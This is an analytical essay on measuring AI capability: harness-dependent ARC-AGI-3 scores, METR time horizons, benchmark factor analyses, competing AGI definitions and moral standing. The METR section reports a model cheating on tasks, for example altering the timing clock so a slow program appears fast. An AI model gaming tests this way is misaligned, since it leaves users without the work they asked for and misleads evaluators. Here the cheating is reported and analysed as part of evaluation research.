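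Harding and Sharadin's definition is easy to meet because it requires success only under "some conditions". A model that got 95% of a set of questions right with one phrasing and 10% with each of nineteen others would count as able to answer them. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead averages over prompts, which would give this model a score of only about 14%. The paper calls an ability latent if prompting can bring it out and absent if the model needs more training. The average matters to a customer who doesn't know the good phrasing, while the best prompt matters to someone worried about misuse, because a determined criminal will look for it.

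It is also much easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one. A defender of the model can always blame a failure on the prompt, just as a defender of Macphail can always blame a fish's failure on its eyesight. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) warns against inferring anything from one failed question, because the question may have been ambiguous or the scoring software may have misread the answer. It looks instead for stable patterns across groups of similar questions.

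Testers can also narrow down the cause of a failure by doing part of the task for the model. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) compares how often models that handle both images and text succeed when they work alone, when they receive correct answers to the earlier steps, and when they receive wrong ones. For example, a model might have to calculate a shop's sales growth from a photograph of a bar chart. If it succeeds 40% of the time alone and 95% of the time when given the sales figures, it can calculate growth but has trouble reading charts. If it succeeds only 45% of the time with the figures, it has trouble with the calculation too.

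### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides the clearest recent example of a score that depends on test conditions. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, which runs the series of tests that began with Chollet's grid puzzles, scored OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, at 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to experiment to learn what each action does and how to win. The score depends on how many actions the player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it.

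The two harnesses differ in what they let the model keep as it plays. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
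|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, the Provider Adapter also cut the cost of the test from about $26,000 to $17,000. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained why memory matters so much here. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with ARC Prize's harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, the score rose to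 38.3%.

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model was better than its score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. They also suggest that lost reasoning isn't the whole explanation. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra should have had little private reasoning to lose, yet its score rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Much of that gain probably came from a better record of the game.

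Comparisons between models are misleading when they ignore differences in the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large, and it is due to the model because the harness was the same.

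### The model or the combined system

Barack and Jaegle attribute each score to a different agent-in-context. Harding and Sharadin define the language model more narrowly, as the calculation that produces its predictions, and treat everything around it as test conditions. They call this largely a convention, and suggest counting a feature as part of the model to the extent that testers hold it fixed. An unusually elaborate harness might count as a new model.

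Their definition implies that Astra can play these games well, because it reliably does so under some conditions. This seems right as long as the harness doesn't supply the strategy. If the harness contained a list of winning moves, the model could score highly just by copying them. The Provider Adapter gives Astra back what it has already seen or worked out, without adding instructions for winning. If an examiner wiped a chess player's memory after every move, we wouldn't blame her for losing, and we would still credit her with any wins after he stopped.

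One way to find out how much the harness contributes is to put a weaker model in it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, so these settings can't solve the games by themselves. (Sol played the public games and Astra a different set, so we can't compare the two scores exactly.)

With other harnesses, it is harder to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Astra wrote these programs itself, but it couldn't have run them without the harness, and the human players had no such help. ARC Prize therefore describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Strands Agents, which makes software for AI agents,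 claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. If this company's claim about its own product is correct, Opus 5 is much closer to Astra on these games than it appears from their Standard scores, but we can't determine which is better from a test on which both score nearly 100%.

Different purposes can call for different scores. Someone who will use Astra through OpenAI's own products, which keep its reasoning, should look at the score for the combined system. A programmer who plans to build a harness without these features will learn more from the Standard score. A government worried about what criminals could do with a model needs to know the highest score anyone can get, because it should assume that criminals will build the best harness they can.

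Researchers comparing models can test them all under the same conditions or test each under the conditions that suit it best. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a Holistic Agent Leaderboard that takes the first approach, using one shared harness across nine benchmarks. But the same conditions can hold back one model more than another. Harding and Sharadin would take the second approach, but then one company may spend a month tuning its harness while another spends an afternoon. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* includes results from both shared and tuned harnesses.

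### The length of task a model can do

METR, a nonprofit research group, measures a model's ability by how long tasks take people. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records or estimates the time each one takes. It then gives the tasks to a model and fits a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer for people. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running. A model with a four-hour horizon may take ten minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

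On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% but only 27 minutes at 80%. Both figures come from one curve, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)<sup>b</sup>)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. For Opus 4.5, h is 289 minutes, and the 80% figure implies that b is about 0.58. If the curve holds further out, the model would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about seven minutes, and still manage more than a fifth of tasks that take a person a forty-hour week.

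The curve is more informative than any single horizon. A programmer who can check each result in a minute might use a model that fails half the time, while a hospital that can't check results would need a success rate well above 80%. The choice of success rate can also change which model is ahead. For example, a hypothetical model with horizons of three hours at 50% and forty minutes at 80% would be behind Opus 4.5 at 50% but ahead of it at 80%.

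Even at a fixed rate, the horizon depends on how testers score the attempts. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on its tasks. It calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

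METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

The three methods measure different things. Suppose a task is to make a program run faster, and the model alters the clock that times it. Counting the attempt as a failure is right if we want to know how often customers get what they asked for, because the customer still has a slow program. Counting it as a success is right if we want to know how good the model is at getting a high score by any means. Leaving it out is closest to Harding and Sharadin's approach, because the model wasn't trying to do the task the testers had in mind. They warn that a result is less trustworthy when few real attempts remain, and METR had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks.

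Horizons are uncertain even without cheating. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The uncertainty is greater for stronger models because few of the tasks are hard enough for them. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. The Decoder also reports that METR didn't think Sol was far ahead of other leading models. METR based this view partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, which makes sense only if results on different tests tend to agree.

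### A common factor in AI scores

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others, just as people with large vocabularies tend to be good at rotating shapes. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% in typical studies of people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks.

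A model's score in mathematics helps predict its score in biology, which is good evidence that scores reflect something more stable than the quirks of each test. If results depended mainly on whether a prompt happened to suit the model, the first score would be a poor predictor of the second.

The strong common factor in benchmark scores is weaker evidence that models have one general ability. Ilić and Gignac didn't call their factor artificial general intelligence, because they thought that label would require tests of spatial as well as verbal ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* takes the strong factor partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. The number of factors also varies between studies. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension,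 language modelling and reasoning. The comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of a model's size, so part of what these studies measure may be that larger models are better at most things.

Time has a similar effect. Among children aged 5 to 15, scores on vocabulary and running tests would correlate strongly because older children do better at both. Newer models likewise do better than older ones at nearly everything. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tried to remove this effect. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and science, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation. When he compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date, one factor still accounted for 77%.

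Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened since companies began releasing models that reason at length before answering. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models released from March 2023 to March 2024 to 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, which Krakauer warns is too few to confirm a change. With four models and four unrelated tests, chance alone would produce a first factor of about 60% on average, so the 64% figure is very weak evidence of how strong the factor is among reasoning models.

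Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, uses the agreement between benchmarks to put models on one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get about half marks, and a more able one should do better. Epoch can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, much as chess ratings let us compare players who have never played each other, as long as games with other players link them.

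The index is useful for tracking progress when old benchmarks become too easy, but a single number can't show that one model is better at programming and another at biology. It also depends on the conditions of the original tests, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning would lower the model's scores and cause the index to understate its ability.

### Rating what tasks demand

José Hernández-Orallo, Lexin Zhou and their colleagues use several scales instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes 18 sets of criteria for rating what a question demands, such as how much reasoning or specialised knowledge it needs. A language model applies the criteria, so the method can cover thousands of questions. Some of the scales record other reasons a question might be hard or easy, such as whether someone could guess the answer.

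The researchers can then profile each model by measuring how its success falls as each demand rises. This resembles METR's curve, with levels of demand in place of hours. They studied 15 language models on 63 tasks and used the ratings to predict whether a model would answer a particular question correctly. The predictions were better than those of methods that used the question's text without rating its demands, especially for tasks and benchmarks that the predictor hadn't seen.

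Suppose a law firm is choosing between two models to check its contracts, and both score 70% on a general legal test. The first fails mostly on questions that need rare knowledge, and the second on questions that need a long chain of reasoning. Their average scores give the firm no reason to prefer either. But if the firm rates its own contracts on these two demands and finds that most need a lot of reasoning and little specialised knowledge, it should expect the first model to do better.

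This partly answers the objection about context. When a model moves from one set of tasks to another, the demands of the tasks are part of what changes, and if we can measure those demands, we can predict much of the change in its score. But the demands of an ARC-AGI-3 game were the same under both harnesses, so to predict Astra's two scores, we would also need to know what each harness let it remember. The method depends on choosing the right scales, too. If the contracts are hard for a reason that none of the scales measures, the predictions will be wrong.

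### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A common factor among benchmarks means that scores on one help predict scores on others. But in a 2026 article in *AI Magazine*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that benchmark scores often poorly predict what AI systems can do in real-world settings. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her view that we lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition.

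She gives several reasons in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, a written version of a lecture from December 2025. The test questions may have been in a model's training data, or may resemble it closely enough for the model to adapt a known answer. A model may exploit an accidental pattern in the questions. Testers often report only the share of correct answers, without checking whether the model is still right when they repeat or reword a question. They also give models exams designed for people, where a good mark may mean less for a machine, as Chollet argued about chess.

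Mitchell wants AI researchers to borrow methods from people who study animals and babies. Her first example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. He could do this even without his trainer there, and a panel that investigated him in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans was using small changes in the questioner's expression as cues to stop tapping.

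Pfungst's experiment is much like Harding and Sharadin's test for trying. A horse that is adding should do equally well whether or not the questioner knows the answer, because the questioner's knowledge doesn't change the sum. Giving Hans more sums whose answers the questioner knew would not have exposed the problem, because he would have kept getting them right.

Mitchell and her colleagues looked for the same kind of problem in AI models, using simpler versions of Chollet's grid puzzles. They asked OpenAI's o3 and two other models to state the rule behind each puzzle as well as draw the answer. When the models drew the right grid, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' other rules were wrong, and some fitted the examples by accident, for instance by using the code numbers that stood for colours. At these rates, if a model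 and a person each got 80 of 100 puzzles right, the model would have solved about 56 in the intended way and the person about 72.

Scores can also understate a model's ability. The models did badly when Mitchell's group showed them pictures instead of numbers, but they sometimes stated the right rule and then failed to apply it because they had misjudged the size of the grid. Psychologists call the underlying ability competence, to distinguish it from performance. Jean Piaget saw that babies under about nine months didn't search for hidden objects, and concluded that they didn't know the objects still existed. Many later psychologists think that the babies know this but can't yet remember the object for long enough, or coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

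The models in these experiments are older than Astra, so the percentages may no longer apply to the best systems. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score is also harder to explain by a rule that happens to work, because Astra has to act on its hypothesis about the game over many turns and gets feedback when the hypothesis is wrong. But Mitchell's advice about method doesn't depend on the old results. A researcher could change the colours in an ARC-AGI-3 game, which shouldn't affect how it is played, or reverse one of the controls, which should, and see whether the model adjusts as quickly as people do.

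## Whether the definition needs a threshold

Even a well-designed test only gives a system a score, and the task-based definition sets no score at which intelligence begins. A thermostat measures a room's temperature and turns the heating on and off to keep the house close to 20 degrees, a task it does well. If intelligence is the ability to accomplish tasks, then a thermostat has a little, the parcel-sorting robot has more, and a dog has much more than either. Critics object that intelligence proper doesn't start at any point on this scale between the thermostat and Einstein, so the definition seems to miss what people mean when they call Einstein intelligent and the thermostat not.

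The minimum that Barack and Jaegle set excludes rocks. They point out that a rock has no potential to play tennis at all, which is different from playing it extremely badly.

The thermostat is above this minimum because it controls the temperature more steadily than most people would by hand, so this is not the line the critics want. The minimum applies to one task at a time. The thermostat is no better than the rock at tennis, and someone who can't read music falls below the minimum for playing from a score. The rock is an easy case because the definition covers only agents, and a rock isn't one, since it takes in no information and does nothing in response. A practice wall returns balls far more reliably than a beginner does, but we don't say that it plays tennis well.

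### Tall, wet and full

Defenders of the definition can reply that "intelligent" is a gradable word, like "tall". No exact height separates tall people from everyone else, but the word is still useful. If Ana is 180 cm and Maria is 165 cm, we know Ana is taller without deciding whether either of them is tall. When we need a cut-off, we choose one for a purpose. A fairground ride might have a minimum height of 140 cm because its safety bar won't hold anyone shorter.

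The owner of the parcel-sorting robot can choose a cut-off in the same way. Suppose a person sorts parcels for 25 cents each and gets 99% right, the robot sorts them for 5 cents each, and each mistake costs $4 to fix. The person costs 29 cents a parcel, including 4 cents for mistakes on average. The robot is cheaper if its mistakes cost less than 24 cents a parcel, so it has to get more than 94% right. If the parcels contain medicines and a mistake costs $20, it has to get more than 98% right. At 95%, the robot is good enough for ordinary parcels in the bright warehouse but not for medicines. Neither cut-off marks the point at which a machine becomes intelligent, and the owner doesn't need to know that point to decide whether to use the robot.

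Some gradable words have fixed cut-offs. A towel is wet if it has any water on it, and a glass is full only when it can hold no more. If "intelligent" worked like "wet", the thermostat would be intelligent, and if it worked like "full", nothing would be, because no agent succeeds at everything. In everyday use it works more like "tall", whose cut-off depends on the comparison. A woman who calls her dog intelligent usually means that it is intelligent for a dog, so she can add that it can't count without contradicting herself.

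Unlike a ranking by height, a ranking of two agents by intelligence often depends on how much each task counts. Calling an agent intelligent is more like calling a house big, since one house may have more floor space and another more rooms. The definition therefore doesn't need a threshold to be useful, but anyone who sets one has to choose the tasks first.

### Four places to put the line for AGI

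Most recent arguments about thresholds concern artificial general intelligence, not thermostats. To set a threshold for AGI, someone has to choose the tasks, the people to compare the system with, and how well it must do. (Majumdar's specification also includes the resources it may use.)

The best-known definition of AGI, in OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind rank systems by the percentage of skilled adults they outperform. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) summarises their scheme. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes levels of generality. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and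 proficiency of a well-educated adult.

| Definition | Tasks | Comparison group | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Economically valuable work | "Humans" | Better than people at most of it |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" level | A wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills | Skilled adults | At least the 50th percentile on most tasks |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, top level | Human cognitive tasks in every domain | None | Success at all of them |
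| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten cognitive abilities | A well-educated adult | 100% |

The charter's "most" is hard to apply because there is more than one way to measure work. Imagine an economy of 100 workers, in which 60 earn $30,000 a year for nursing, building and farming and 40 earn $80,000 for desk work. Suppose a system outperforms people at all the desk work and nothing else. It outperforms only 40 of the 100 workers, but desk work accounts for $3.2 million of the $5 million in total pay, or 64%. The system therefore counts as an AGI only if we measure work by pay rather than by number of workers.

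The system could also stop meeting the charter's definition because its success lowered the price of the work it does. If cheap machines drive the market value of the same desk work down to $1.2 million, that work is worth only 40% of the new total of $3 million. The system would no longer outperform people at most economically valuable work, although it could do everything it did before. The definition is relative to context because it depends on what people will pay for, but its wording hides this.

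### Percentiles and domains

Morris and colleagues base their thresholds on human performance instead of prices. Their Competent level starts at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th and Virtuoso at the 99th, and a Superhuman system outperforms everyone. They rate narrow and general systems separately. Among narrow systems, they rate Deep Blue and AlphaGo as Virtuoso, each at a single game, and assistants such as Siri as Competent at a limited set of tasks. Among general systems, they rate the language models of 2024 as Emerging, the lowest AI level, which corresponds roughly to an unskilled person. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, notes that the Competent level comes closest to what most people had previously meant by AGI.

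A cut-off can rank systems in an odd order when their abilities are uneven. Suppose a system is Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile on most tasks, and "most" means more than half. A system at the 50th percentile on 51% of the tasks and helpless at the rest would then be Competent. Nearly any customer would prefer a system at the 99th percentile on 49% of the tasks and the 49th percentile on the rest, but that system would not qualify.

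The comparison group matters as much as the percentile. For its human baseline, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who do the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Few people in such a sample have drafted a will, so a mediocre program might draft one better than 90% of them and still be worse than 90% of solicitors. If "skilled adults" means people who can already do the task, the program would rank near the bottom of that group.

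Kasirzadeh and Gabriel think Morris and colleagues' division between narrow and general systems is too coarse, so they use six levels, from a system that can't do anything in any domain to one that can do every human cognitive task. AlphaGo is at level 1 because it can do only one thing, and Waymo's driverless car is at level 2 because driving involves several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are at level 3 because they work across several domains, although Claude rates higher on the paper's other scales, such as the complexity of the goals it can pursue. At level 4, a system succeeds in most human cognitive domains.

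This scheme needs a way to count domains, though it doesn't need a sample of people. Suppose a model handles language, arithmetic and programming but not images, sound or navigation. It succeeds in three domains out of six, which is not a majority. If we split language into translation, summarization and conversation, it succeeds in five out of eight and moves up to level 4.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel want the levels to help regulators, and for that purpose the exact boundary matters less. If a system does one job in one industry, a regulator can rely on that industry's rules. If it works in many industries, a failure could spread from one to another, so the rules may need to cover several at once. A regulator can tell these cases apart without deciding whether summary and translation are separate domains.

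### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which groups human mental abilities by how scores on many tests go together. Each ability is worth ten points, and a system with all 100 is an AGI. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
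| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The zeros for memory storage mean that neither model could retain new information, such as the plot of a story it had read or a user's correction. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall while having a form of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

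The totals depend on the weights. If memory storage counted for half and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32%. If we left memory storage out, it would score about 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are one choice among many. Their cut-off doesn't depend on the weights, though, because a system with full marks on every test scores 100% whatever the weights, and a system that misses a mark on any test with a positive weight scores less. So people can agree on whether a system has reached the cut-off even if they disagree about the weights, and therefore about how far it still has to go.

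This agreement depends on a very demanding threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered every ability tested, not merely someone with a degree. Suppose an educated adult has a 90% chance of full marks on each of the ten abilities. If the results were independent, only about 35% of such adults would get full marks on all ten. The true share would be higher, because people who do well on one ability tend to do well on others. But a brilliant lawyer who is blind would still fall short, though nobody would conclude that she lacked general intelligence.

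As with Wang's definition, the scores also depend on whether we count a harness's saved notes as part of the system. A tester might give the model and harness together several points for memory storage but withhold them from the model alone. Hendrycks and colleagues describe long conversations and external search as "capability contortions", workarounds that can hide a missing ability. For a company hiring out the work, the notes are enough if the model finds the right one at the right time. But Hendrycks and colleagues have reason to discount the notes, because they expect the workaround to fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience.

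### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that the contract's "AGI clause" used the charter's definition and could have cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built such a system. The companies also reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this kind of test because narrow technologies, such as the iPhone, can earn enormous sums. Profit can be verified, but it is a poor guide to how many kinds of task a system can do.

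The old clause raised the question of who would decide whether AGI had been reached. Aguilera Briones argues that a definition isn't false just because its author profits from it, but that a public standard needs to be more independent. The companies partly addressed this in an agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced in October. An independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, even if AGI came sooner, but could lose access to confidential research methods earlier.

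The companies dropped the clause six months later. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to the models through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty". According to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), the panel is gone, and OpenAI has no formal duty to announce reaching AGI.

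The change seems to have lasted. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026), which covers Microsoft's results for July to September 2026, still describes the April agreement as governing the payments. Microsoft received $10 billion from its deals with OpenAI in those three months, but didn't say how much was revenue share and how much was payment for cloud services. Sums this large probably help explain why the companies switched to two dates and a cap from a threshold that experts would have had to argue about.

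OpenAI still uses the term AGI elsewhere. The day before the new agreement, Altman (2026) repeated in *Our principles* that the company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but did not define AGI. A vague term causes fewer problems in a mission than in a contract, because no payment falls due when the mission succeeds.

### One system, two verdicts

Aguilera Briones used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He checked the claim against several kinds of definition, and it passed only where task performance was enough. It failed on definitions based on a hierarchy of capabilities, tests of human mental abilities, or efficiency in learning new skills. He couldn't decide whether it met economic definitions because he lacked evidence about how far the systems could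 replace workers. He selected the definitions and judged the results himself, and says others still need to repeat the exercise.

GPT-5's scores show how such a split arises. It got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, and nine out of ten for general knowledge, but zero for storing memories. It has a good claim to be an AGI if an AGI only has to match a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, but it isn't close if an AGI has to match that adult on every ability in the table. Two people can therefore accept every score and still disagree about whether GPT-5 is an AGI, and more testing of GPT-5 wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

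Aguilera Briones adds that the arrival claim sounds stronger than it is. "A well-educated adult" suggests somebody who can read, remember, see, listen and plan, but the claim requires the system to outperform her only on "many" tasks, so the tasks it can't do don't count against it.

In *Nature* in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made a more careful case that AI already has human-level intelligence. No individual person can do everything that people collectively can, so they think it is unfair to require this of a machine. This is a strong objection to any definition that most people would fail, including a strict reading of the 100% score, but a weaker objection to a requirement that nearly everyone meets. For example, most adults can learn a colleague's name on Monday and use it on Friday, and a system that can't do this lacks something that even ordinary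 human intelligence includes.

Similarly, people can agree that GPT-6 Astra scored nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness but disagree about whether it is an AGI. Playing unfamiliar games is not economically valuable work, so the score is indirect evidence at best under the charter's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues count the ARC puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven of the ten points, so full marks there would have raised its total only from 57 to 60. Under Chollet's definition, the score means little until we know how much practice on similar games went into it.

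### Whether anything changes at the line

An AGI threshold would deserve more attention if it marked a real change, as water's boiling point does, rather than a line drawn by convention, like the temperature at which we call water warm. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no level of capability will bring a sudden change in AI's effects on the world, because those effects depend on how people and organisations adopt it, which takes time. If they are right, a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give a hospital or a government no particular reason to act immediately.

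Their argument fits most of the economy well. A law firm that buys a better contract checker still has to connect it to its files, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The argument fits less well where AI might improve itself. In Chalmers's argument, machines level off if each gain is only half the last, but keep improving if the gains don't shrink. A modest improvement in the machines' ability to build their successors could make the difference between these two cases, and that would be a consequential threshold. But this threshold concerns only one ability, and a system could reach it without being able to recognise a melody or remember a film.

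Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this by separately defining other kinds of AI, including one that could engineer a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, one that could carry out sophisticated attacks on power grids or banks, and one that could do all the work of developing better AI without people. They say some of these could arrive before AGI. A government that prepared for cyberattacks only after a system reached 100% could therefore be too late. It would do better to set a threshold for each danger, just as the owner of the parcel-sorting robot needs a higher threshold for medicines.

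### Moral standing

People also want a threshold to tell them which AI systems have moral standing, meaning that we owe them something for their own sake and could wrong them, for example by deleting them. The task-based definition can't provide this threshold by itself. It covers what a system can do and leaves out consciousness and sentience (the capacity to feel things such as pleasure and pain), so a higher score doesn't show that a system feels anything.

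Many philosophers would welcome this separation. The utilitarian Peter Singer holds that a being has interests only if it can suffer or enjoy things, so a mouse, unlike a stone, has an interest in not being kicked. On this view, intelligence doesn't give anyone moral standing. A newborn baby would fail almost every test in this field, but her pain matters. A machine that outperformed every lawyer and mathematician would have no moral standing if it felt nothing.

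Other philosophers tie moral standing to what an agent can do with its mind. Immanuel Kant based the respect we owe people on their rational agency, the capacity to set their own ends and act for reasons. In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues consider the related possibility that an AI system could have moral standing through "robust agency" even if it wasn't conscious. Roughly, such a system would pursue goals using states that work like beliefs, desires and intentions.

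If they are right, some of the abilities the task-based definition measures bear on moral standing. A system that plans for weeks, notices that its plan has failed and makes a better one is more likely to have something like goals than one that sorts a list. But ability alone isn't enough. Block's table of conversations could produce explanations of plans and regrets as convincing as any person's, although it only looks up each sentence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Waymo's car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the same high rating for the complexity of their goals, and few people think we owe a car anything because it can balance speed against safety. Someone who bases moral standing on agency has to say what more is needed, such as the ability to reflect on a goal and give it up. They then have to look for evidence of how the system does this, as well as whether it succeeds.
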